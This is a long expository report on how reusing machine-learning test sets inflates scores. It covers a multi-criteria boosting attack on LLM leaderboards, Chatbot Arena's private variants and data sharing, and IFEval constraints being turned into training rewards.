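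None of this makes reuse harmless in general. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for a model's settings and found that roughly 40% ended on settings that do at least slightly worse on new data than some the search had already found. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that no earlier study had isolated the case in which developers tune every model in a comparison on the test itself.

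Moritz Hardt, who worked on both the Ladder and the Kaggle study, has since written a book on why benchmarks worked, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). He concludes that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, not their scores. In his preview of the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he cites ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web images to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible while matching its size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

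Hardt doesn't think this stability carries over to language models. One reason is that they learn from huge web crawls, and a worse model may have seen more material resembling the test. He suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing, so that they are equally prepared. Another reason is that developers now combine scores on many tasks into one ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones. Having many tasks also makes the test set easier to overfit.

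### Many ways to be best

The Ladder protects a test because new records are rare, which is true when there is only one ranking. But a language model may get separate scores for mathematics, coding and safety, which users weigh differently, and each weighting produces its own ranking. Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask what happens to the Ladder's guarantee in that case in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*

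They give a small example with two criteria. Each model has an error rate on both, and lower is better.

| Model | Error on first criterion | Error on second criterion | Equal weights | Second criterion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Under equal weights, model 2 beats model 1 and sets a record, while model 3 does not. A Ladder using only that ranking would reveal nothing new about model 3. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, model 3 sets a record by a wide margin. Each model has now been the best under some ranking, so the server has had to report on all three.

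In Allouah and Duchi's general setting, a developer submits a model in each round and a user requests a weighting. The server reports only the best score so far under that weighting, which is no more than the Ladder would report. They then ask how large the test must be for all those reports to be accurate after k submissions, at some fixed level of accuracy. The answer depends on the number of criteria, d:

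- If d stays fixed, the necessary test size grows with log k, as it does for the Ladder.
- If d is at least some constant times log k, the necessary size grows with √k, as it does when the server must give an accurate score for every submission.

Between the two, the cost rises exponentially with the number of criteria.

The difficulty comes from the number of models that can become best one after another, each by a clear margin under some weighting. Allouah and Duchi call this number the frontier capacity and prove that it can grow exponentially with d. They then take a long sequence of such models and add a small chance fluctuation to each one's score. The fluctuation is smaller than the margin, so every model still sets a record under its own weighting, and a rule that reports only records still reveals every fluctuation.

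Publishing only the winner's name doesn't keep scores secret either. A contestant can submit two models together, one with an unknown score and one built to have a chosen score, see which wins, and repeat with a better guess until they find the unknown score.

Restricting the comparisons helps. If users may rank models only on one criterion at a time, the frontier capacity grows only in proportion to d, and it takes about as many criteria as submissions to reach the √k regime. Allouah and Duchi also designed a version of the Ladder for many criteria. It keeps a new model's scores only if they are clearly better under some permitted weighting, and it adds noise to them before release. This restores the log k growth when there are few criteria, but their theorem shows that no method can do so when there are many.

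The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so we can't use it to determine which regime a laboratory is in if it follows about 50 priority evaluations, the figure Lambert gives. This is true even though 50 is well above the natural logarithm of a million, which is about 14.

### The attack on language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also tested the weakness on real results archived from four collections of language-model tests. Two were versions of HELM, an evaluation project begun at Stanford. The others were LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions to limit leakage, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with downloadable weights.

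This attack is the boosting attack with language models in place of coin tosses. The attacker picks two good models with different strengths, such as Grok 4 and o3 on the benchmark HELM Capabilities. Each submission is a router, a randomly chosen rule that sends each question to one of the two models. No router is inherently better than the others, but some score higher on the test items by luck. After thousands of submissions, the attacker uses the feedback to select promising routers and combines them by majority vote into a final router.

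With single-score feedback, the attacker learned a router's overall score only when it beat all previous scores. With multi-criteria feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. Both rules resemble the Ladder's, but without its margin.

Allouah and Duchi kept aside part of each benchmark as an audit test. They counted a false winner whenever the final router ranked first against the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. These are the rates over 250 random splits of each benchmark:

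| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused test items | False winners, multi-criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 0.932 | 0.560 |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 0.992 | 0.008 |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 1.000 | 0.612 |
| Average | | | 0.952 | 0.485 |

The attacker made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial, so every first place was false.

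The average for single scores, 0.485, covers a range from almost never to three times in four. The contrast with multi-criteria feedback is clearest on HELM Lite, where multi-criteria feedback revealed the task scores of about 13,000 random routers per trial. The single score revealed only two routers in all 250 trials, because random routers hardly ever beat the best genuine model's score. On LiveBench, a router probably needed little luck to come first, because the test had only 204 items and one of the two models behind the routers was the top genuine model.

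A margin like the Ladder's reduced false winners but didn't close the gap between multi-criteria and single-score feedback. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a percentage point on HELM Capabilities, the false-winner rate fell to 66.8% with multi-criteria feedback and to 8.4% with a single score. Larger margins lowered the rates further but also began to hide real improvements.

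This was a deliberate attack, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into the same problem. Developers don't usually submit 30,000 random mixtures of two models. Their models take effort to build and resemble one another, which may protect the test much as it seems to have protected ImageNet. But developers also have reasons to try many versions and publish the best, as some did with private variants on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. Settling the question would require tracing which task scores guided which later models, then checking the gains on fresh items. The attack undermines the argument that today's leaderboards must be safe because developers respond only to clear improvements, but without that evidence it doesn't show that the leaderboards are wrong.

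### Fresh items from the same source

All these results measure error as the gap between a model's reported score and its true accuracy, defined as its average accuracy over the distribution that supplied the test items. Kaggle's private items are a random sample from the same pool as the public ones, and so are Allouah and Duchi's held-out items.

The three versions of the new ImageNet test all used correctly labelled photographs from the same website. Yet the choice of version changed accuracy by as much as the full range of accuracy across nearly all models since AlexNet.

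The theory does not cover whether the items represent the construct. A gain from narrowing holds up on fresh items of the same kind, so neither the Ladder nor a private test set would detect it. For the same reason, a parallel form of the official test did not reveal the apparent narrowing in the urban district that Koretz and colleagues studied.

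## Chatbot Arena: votes that rank models and also train them

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can put a question to two chatbots and vote for the better reply. The questions therefore change every day, and because users do the grading, there is no hidden answer key to extract. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and several other universities started the site in 2023, and it has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. Developers routinely quote its rankings when they launch a model. By June 2026 users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Developers also receive conversations from the site, which they can use to train the next models they enter.

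### From votes to a score

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how a comparison works. A visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes that A is better, B is better, they tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

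A plain win rate would flatter a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead fits the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that people also use to rank sports teams. It gives each model i a strength βᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Arena finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them to a more readable scale:

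score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) × β.

On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner, and a model with a 17-point lead only 52.4%. The scores are also noisy. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calculates a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against opponents of similar strength, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

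Arena's ranking formula assumes unbiased sampling, meaning that the votes behind a published score are representative of how the model usually performs. It can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, using opponents they have in common, but only if the kind of question stays roughly the same. If Tom beats Susan at chess and Susan beats Ronald at tennis, we can't tell how Tom would do against Ronald at either game.

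Singh and colleagues simulated a site that retires a model before its mix of questions changes. Model D won 10% of its battles against model B on one task and 80% on another. When the site retired D before the second task became common, two of the four models ended up ranked too high and the other two, including D, too low. Arena's real questions have changed more gradually than the simulated ones, with prompts in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But in the spring of 2025, 205 of the 243 public models appeared in almost no battles, so most of the scores came from an older mix of questions.

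### Private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* was written by a group of researchers, most of whom worked at Cohere, a company that develops language models and enters them on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began looking into Arena after noticing that it showed their open model less often than proprietary ones.

Between January and March 2025, researchers recorded 5,864 battles on the site and asked the models who they were. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the questions did not affect the rankings. On the main leaderboard, 27 unreleased models identified themselves as Meta's in the lead-up to the Llama 4 release, ten as Google's, and seven as Amazon's. These answers are imperfect evidence of a model's origin, and seven of the Meta variants, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, were identified from only one to four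 answers each. Arena did not dispute the number in its reply.

Developers saw each variant's score in private and could choose to publish only one. This let them select for lucky scores, which violates the assumption of unbiased sampling. To see how much scores could vary by chance, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

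Arena objected that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals (it gives the lower score as 1054), so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, and if the intervals of roughly ±21 points are the usual 95% ones, the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But Singh and colleagues did not claim that the copies differed. A developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains from the noise whether or not the gap is statistically significant. The 38-point gap between the two larger versions is about 2.2 standard errors, which suggests that voters preferred one of them.

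For more than two variants, the paper relies on simulation, and its figures conflict. The summary at the head of the relevant section gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants, while the main text and appendix give about 50 points for twenty. More variants can only raise the expected maximum, so the same simulation could not have produced both. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper, because Arena's reply criticizes a plot with gains above 100 points and says that the two sides were working on amendments. The appendix explains the 50-point figure, but that figure depends on how much the simulated variants differ in true strength, which Singh and colleagues had to assume.

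The two sides' estimates are much closer when the gain comes from luck alone. For fifty identical variants with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points, using an approximation that overestimates it; an exact calculation with their standard error gives about 14. Arena estimates about 11 points for fifty tests and 3,000 votes. The larger gains in the paper appear only when the variants differ in true strength. In the appendix, Singh and colleagues assume a standard deviation of 20 points in true strength and calculate that the best of fifty variants would be about 56 points above the average one. They note that this "bias" would remain however many votes came in.

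Most of the winner's expected lead would remain because, with 20 points of real variation and about 6 of noise, roughly 91% of it reflects a real difference in how much voters like the model. Arena is right that a test works as intended when it helps a developer find its best version. But comparisons between developers become less reliable, because one that tests twenty versions will probably find a better one than an equally capable rival that tests only one. The published score may therefore be accurate for the model but mislead someone who uses it to judge the developer.

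Arena also argues that fresh votes soon remove the selection bias. They do remove the part due to luck, but how fast depends on whether the old votes are kept. If 3,000 lucky votes stay in the calculation, another 3,000 fresh ones only halve the inflation in the score. Discarding the early votes and scoring the released model only on new ones is cleaner. Neither method would help if a variant won by flattering its voters, because the fresh votes come from the same kind of voter answering the same kind of question.

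On fairness, Arena replied that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that everyone may test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, and some of those laboratories may well not have known they could ask.

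### Who receives the conversations

A developer that serves its model through its own interface sees every prompt that Arena sends to the model. Developers whose models run on somebody else's servers could ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models. The more often a developer's models appear, the more it learns about what Arena users ask.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena called the estimate for open models far too low and gave an official figure of 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because Arena's figure covers both groups of open models, which together received 38.6% by Singh and colleagues' estimate.

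Arena partly controls how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues recorded one-day appearance rates as high as 34% for a Google model and an OpenAI model, compared with about 3% for models from smaller laboratories. These peaks come from days with one or two hundred battles, so they exaggerate the typical difference. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Running private variants also brings in data. When Cohere ran three instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

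This matters more because some questions repeat. Singh and colleagues checked 197,217 single-turn conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates cut an average month's prompts by about 20%. Of the December prompts, 7.3% came back word for word in January, or 9% counting very close paraphrases. This leakage is mild, since more than 90% of prompts were new and a repeated prompt comes with no official answer to memorize. A developer with a month of Arena data gains more from knowing which subjects, languages and puzzles are popular than from seeing some of next month's questions in advance.

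### What training on Arena data did to one model

To estimate how much that knowledge helps, Singh and colleagues made three fine-tuned versions of the same base model, a small one with 7 billion parameters from Cohere's Command family. Each version trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step. The versions differed only in the share of examples from Arena battles, which was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

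They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that Arena's organizers had chosen from users' submissions. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as an outside check.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
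| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. If Arena's voters had voted as the judge did, this would equal a gain of about 200 points on Arena's scale, with about 150 of those points coming from the first 30% of Arena data. Singh and colleagues did not try to find the best mixture.

They conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and do not generalize. The first half of the experiment is persuasive, but MMLU can't support that conclusion. It asks factual questions with four possible answers, so a model that learned to explain things more clearly or follow requests more closely would win more conversations and score the same on MMLU. We'd therefore expect flat scores whether the model had become narrower, learned to exploit the judge or really improved at chat. The scores also don't move consistently, since the version with 70% Arena data did better than the one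 with 30%. A more useful audit would have asked people who don't use Arena to try the three versions on questions from their own work, then checked the facts in the answers as well as asking which answer they liked.

The grader is another weakness. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge and no human votes, and that a gain there does not guarantee a gain on the site. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings that Arena's own organizers had reported, so the objection is in tension with how the organizers had presented the test. But newer evidence supports Arena's objection. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compares judge-based rankings with Arena's human one, using different models as the fixed opponent. For a dozen such opponents, Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement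 between rankings, ran from 0.43 to 0.54. Leaving ties aside, this means the judge and the voters put only about 71% to 77% of pairs of models in the same order.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of Arena prompts from the effect of Arena-style answers, and the improvement could come from either. Because Arena users repeat one another, the training data may have included near copies of some of the 500 test prompts. The experiment does show that a modest amount of Arena data can greatly raise a small model's score on Arena-like prompts. Singh and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because large developers have more data. They may be right, but those developers' best models also start out much better, so they have less room to improve than a 7B model with a win rate of 23.5%.

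### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta caused a small scandal in April 2025 when it announced Llama 4 Maverick with an Arena score from a different model than the one it released for download. The announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *Llama 4*, gave a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which placed second on the leaderboard.

Meta had mentioned in its documentation that the Arena entry was "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Arena's organizers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference, and they changed their policies. They then tested the released version, which ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of them fairly old by then, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark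 rankings*. The article also reproduces a user's post that puts the released version in 32nd place.

Arena's style control, which adjusts scores for features such as length and formatting, partly tests the common claim that this case proves Arena rewards style over substance. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the experimental version dropped from second place to fifth with the adjustment, a small part of the distance to 32nd. The experimental version may also have had a warmth or chattiness that the adjustment doesn't capture, or it may have been better at conversation. Nobody outside Meta could find out by running it on other tests, because Meta hadn't released it.

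This hardly matters to someone choosing a model. The score of 1417 may have been a fair measure of how much voters liked the experimental, chat-tuned version, but someone choosing a model couldn't download that version. Arena could correct the error by testing the model Meta released. If Meta had released the chat-tuned version, the error would have been much harder to detect, because new votes would presumably have confirmed its high rank.

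### Whether pleasing voters is the goal

Arena's organizers also defend data sharing on the grounds that, as Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) summarizes their argument in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, it helps developers optimize for the preferences of millions of people. A chatbot is meant to be useful to its users, so a developer who learns what they want and supplies it has improved the product.

The argument works if Arena is meant to measure which of two answers its users prefer. The score measures that directly, so a model trained to win these comparisons has improved at what Arena is meant to measure. But many people read the leaderboard as a ranking of general ability or usefulness, and that reading needs further support. Singh and colleagues give some reasons to doubt it. Arena's users lean towards software developers, and in one public sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions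 mention Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out many long documents.

Voters also judge an answer soon after reading it. They can tell whether it's clear and friendly, but often not whether a medical claim is true or a program will fail later. A developer who trains on their votes therefore rewards clarity and friendliness whether or not the answer is correct.

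### Releasing all the data

Singh and colleagues want Arena to limit each developer's private variants. Dominguez-Olmedo, who has studied how models prepare for benchmarks, thinks that even with that limit, the large laboratories would still have their existing data and the money to buy more preference data elsewhere. He proposes that Arena release all the data it has collected so that every developer can train on it.

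His argument depends on distinguishing training on the test set, which means learning the actual items and is plainly illegitimate, from training on the test task, which means practicing the same kind of work. If the work is answering people in a way they like, practice is a reasonable way to get better at it. On this view, unfairness comes from unequal practice. If everyone had all of Arena's data, any further data a rich laboratory bought would add less and less. Moritz Hardt similarly suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them.

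The proposal would probably make the rankings fairer between developers, and academic researchers would get a large collection of real conversations, which they badly lack. But models would still be unequally prepared. Hardt's method would give every model the same training, whereas a release would let each developer decide how much Arena data to use. A developer that cared about long documents or factual accuracy might use little of it and fall in the rankings for that reason. Older models on the list could not have trained on it at all. Developers with the most models on the site would also keep receiving new prompts before Arena published the next batch.

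Releasing the conversations would also raise a privacy problem, because people type personal things into chatbots and automatic filters don't catch them all. Nor would a release prevent narrowing. If every laboratory practiced for Arena, the ranking might become fairer while the scores became less informative about anything else. Dominguez-Olmedo accepts a similar point. He thinks heavier pressure on the benchmark would force people to ask how much they care about the top of the leaderboard, and that a high score means only that Arena's community likes the model.

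### Voters who became harder to please

All of this assumes that voters judge the same way over time. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption on 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models that did not change during that period. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that met often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

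The rise seems to have come from people getting used to better chatbots, rather than from a change in who was voting or from harder questions. Chen and colleagues found it within the same voters over time, though they can identify a voter only by network address. It also appeared in easy English prompts and in each of the seven most common languages. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023 had been.

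The voters' comparisons held up much better. In 2024, when the data are densest, the share of decisive votes won by the stronger model of a pair showed no measurable trend. A ranking built on comparisons can therefore stay reliable through a change in standards that would make an absolute score unreliable. Training a model on labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" requires more care, because labels from different months reflect different standards. Chen and colleagues found that adjusting for the results of other unchanged models from the same months reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

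This is good news for Arena, but it concerns only the graders. The votes end before Meta's 27 variants appeared, and the study deliberately uses models that stayed the same, so it can't show whether newer models tuned with Arena's data are as good as their rank implies. A stable average also doesn't make first place secure. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Huang and colleagues in which dropping a handful of votes could change which model ranks first.

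### Arena's rules and business in 2026

Arena has adopted some of its critics' recommendations and rejected others. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 30, 2026.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Only the developer receives an unreleased variant's score, and it may withdraw the variant; nobody can stop the test of a public model |
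| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Every developer may test several, within the system's capacity; the policy gives no number |
| Retire proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Public models usually have equal chances, with more battles for new or leading ones |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

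Two rules address the problems of 2025. When a developer has tested a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. In 2025, Arena had planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer who offers early access on Arena must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

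The preliminary label is a sensible response to the risk of selecting a variant that scored well by chance, though the policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the early ones still count. A first rating requires at least 1,000 votes. With that many votes each, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average. Arena also says it reweights the votes so that its choice of battles cannot bias the scores. Reweighting can correct for some pairs meeting more often than others, but not for a developer's choice of which variant to release, because the rejected variants have no public scores to include.

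Private testing has become normal. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on the site under the name "summit", and Google's image model "Nano Banana" got its nickname from an Arena test, according to *Arena (AI platform)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

Arena now also sells evaluations to developers and other companies. LMArena's *AI Evaluations* announced the service, which provides detailed analyses of users' feedback and representative samples of that feedback. Arena presents it as a way for customers to improve their models. The Next Web reports that the service began in September 2025 and had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so this figure reflects the current rate of revenue rather than a year of guaranteed income. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company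 at $3.1 billion in October.

The laboratories that Arena ranks can also be its customers. That gives Arena a reason to keep them happy, but also to protect the credibility of the ranking that attracts them. No published evidence shows that paying changes a model's score. Arena has released its ranking code and some of its votes, so outsiders can check part of the process, but they cannot check the private tests.

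### What is known about training on Arena data

Arena states in its policy that it shares conversation data with the developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models". Cohere has said that the data it received included 43,729 battles involving its own models, with the full conversations, and it fine-tuned two experimental models partly on Arena data. Meta entered a version of Maverick that it had customized for conversation. Arena also trains on its users' votes. The investment research firm Sacra reports in *Arena Public Evaluation Infrastructure* that Arena's product Max, a router that passes each question to a suitable model, learned from more than five million votes.

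The claim that large laboratories train their main models on Arena conversations is an inference. Singh and colleagues think it likely because so much depends on a high rank. They also mention less direct uses, such as adjusting the mix of other training data to resemble Arena's prompts or using a few prompts to generate many similar ones. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, has said that the company competes "for the same dollar" as firms that supply human feedback for post-training, which suggests that customers see the two as substitutes. Companies that pay for human preferences are unlikely to ignore the ones Arena sends them. But no laboratory has published how much Arena data went into a leading model, or what the model's rank would have been without it.

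## Instruction-following tests turned into training rewards

IFEval tests whether models obey precise instructions, such as a word limit. Developers have been more open about their use of IFEval than about their use of Arena data, and in 2024 two of them described making training data from the test's templates. Researchers have since measured how much of the resulting improvement carries over to instructions a model hasn't practiced.

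### Instructions a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test that uses only instructions a short program can check. This avoids the need for human graders, who are slow and expensive, and for judge models, which make mistakes. It also excludes the many instructions that are too vague to grade, such as a request for "a funny tone".

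There are 25 kinds of instruction. Some set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and some require or forbid particular words. Others ask for a format, such as a title in double angle brackets, or for a reply with no commas. Each kind is a template with blanks, so one word-count template yields hundreds of instructions. Zhou and colleagues added one to three instructions to each of a set of ordinary requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited the prompts by hand. The finished test has 541 prompts.

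The usual score is the share of prompts on which a model follows every instruction. GPT-4 scored 76.9% under strict scoring in November 2023. Loose scoring also accepts a reply that passes after the program removes bold marks or the first or last line, so an opening like "Sure, here it is" doesn't make a correct answer fail.

### One word limit, two uses

IFEval came without training data, but its templates were public, so anyone could fill them in to make new instructions. Nvidia did this to train the model described in its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). It took machine-written requests, such as one for an essay about machine learning, and added a random instruction from IFEval's templates to each. Several models answered each prompt, and a Python program checked the answers. Nvidia then trained its model on pairs of answers, using one that passed as the preferred example and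 one that failed as the rejected example.

*Tulu 3* (2024) describes using the templates at every stage of post-training. GPT-4o wrote 29,980 prompts covering all 25 kinds of constraint, with answers for the model to imitate. The team then made preference pairs from the same constraints. Finally, it used the checking programs as a verifiable reward in reinforcement learning on 14,973 prompts.

A word limit shows how little the test differs from the reward. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requires an answer of fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words, and the sample reply of about ten words passes. During evaluation, that pass adds one to the number of prompts the model has passed.

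To use the limit as a reward, the developer attaches it to another request, perhaps for a summary of an article, and changes the number. The model writes an answer y to the prompt x, and the program returns

v(x, y) = 10 if the answer meets the limit, and 0 if it doesn't.

Training then adjusts the model to raise the average of

v(x, y) − β × KL,

where KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting version and β sets the price of drifting. The counting code is the same in both cases, and in neither case does anyone check the facts. "I don't know" is also shorter than 487 words.

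The Tülu 3 team screened its training prompts for overlap with its tests, so this isn't leakage in the ordinary sense. The model practiced familiar constraints on new requests. Any gain could still be limited to those constraints, and only a test with new kinds of constraint would show whether it is.

IFEval had no training set, and the Tülu data has since become one. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), researchers took about 15,000 of the prompts, had a model already trained on them write ten answers to each, and kept the correct ones as 37,000 new training examples. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (2026) trains models on the 29,980 GPT-4o examples and then tests them on IFEval. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, because every model trains on the same examples, but the scores are a poor guide to how well the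 models follow other instructions.

Some developers also use IFEval scores to decide how much instruction data to include. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 88.7% before the new training and 88.2% after the team had adjusted the data mixture. The team cites the remaining gap as a reason for adding more instruction-following data to the final mixture for its large model. That gap is about three of the 541 prompts, or half a point, while the standard error of a single score at this level is about 1.4 points. A difference that small is hardly a reason to add the data, though the data may well have helped.

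### New constraints, much lower scores

The Tülu 3 team wrote an audit test with 52 constraints that IFEval doesn't contain. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on the audit.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, introduced a larger version called IFBench. They made 300 prompts by attaching 58 new constraints to real users' requests, which they had held back from public release. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request. By then, some models with only 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. On IFBench, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models "strongly overfit" to IFEval's constraints.

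They may be right, but the gap doesn't prove it, because they also chose constraints for being hard. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires words that alternate between odd and even numbers of syllables. These are harder than leaving out commas, with or without practice on IFEval. The fall in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet test was ambiguous for the same reason.

To separate difficulty from overfitting, we need a model that hasn't practiced IFEval's constraints. *Tulu 3* contains a rough version of this comparison, made after the first stage of post-training:

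| Training data | IFEval | 52 new constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 72.8% | 17.6% |
| Without the GPT-4o sets | 53.6% | 18.0% |

Even without the practice data, the model scored about 36 points lower on the new constraints than on IFEval, probably in large part because the new constraints are harder. Adding the practice data raised the IFEval score by 19 points but did not improve the score on the new constraints. The team's comparison also removed mathematics and programming problems, but removing the mathematics data alone lowered the IFEval score by only about two points. The uneven gain from the practice data is much better evidence of narrowing than the low scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude.

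The result applies to imitation, and the later stages look better. Preference training raised the same model from 72.8% to 81.1% on IFEval and from 17.6% to 23.9% on the new constraints. Reinforcement learning then added only 1.3 points on IFEval and 0.4 on the new constraints. The IFEval gain may be partly luck, because the team tested the model every 100 steps and picked the version with the best results on IFEval and the mathematics benchmark MATH.

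### Controlled experiments with constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues then varied the training, writing 29 more constraints for it. They started from the version of Tülu 3 8B that had been through preference training but not reinforcement learning. They trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, in this case 16.

In one set of runs, every model was trained on the 29 new training constraints and on 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The model trained on all 25 scored highest on IFEval, but the number of IFEval constraints used in training had much less effect on IFBench scores. Training on IFEval's constraints therefore helped mainly with those constraints.

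Another experiment kept the same constraints but changed the numbers in them. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that didn't overlap with the test's consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's values did as well as those trained on the test's own range, and often better.

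The models may have learned particular numbers instead of learning to count. For sentence limits, the length of ordinary answers could also explain the result. Most answers are shorter than 30 sentences anyway, so a model can satisfy that limit without learning to stop early. Under either explanation, a developer who knows the test's range can raise the score by including that range in training.

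The researchers also left whole categories of constraint out of training. Omitting length or required keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while omitting capital letters or formats such as bullet points hardly changed it, and the model still reached about 89.7%. Transfer from the remaining categories could explain some of this. But the starting model already followed 94% of the format constraints and only 69% of the length constraints, so it had much less to learn about formats.

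A comparison of training methods gave a similar result to the experiment with seen and unseen constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues started from the same model and used the same prompts and checking programs either for GRPO or to make preference pairs. On IFEval, where the constraints were familiar, GRPO scored 89.7% and preference training 79.7%. On IFBench, where the constraints were new, GRPO's stronger optimization against the checker gave it almost no advantage, with scores of 30.6% and 29.3%, a difference of four prompts.

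Models improved on both tests when trained on more varied prompts with up to five or six constraints each, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three and IFBench's at most two.

### The final training run

For the final run, Pyatkin and colleagues combined these lessons, using several constraints per prompt, wider ranges and both sets of training constraints. The table also includes AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare answers to ordinary requests with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for answer length.

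| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting version of Tülu 3 8B | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 68.7 |
| Released Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 68.2 |
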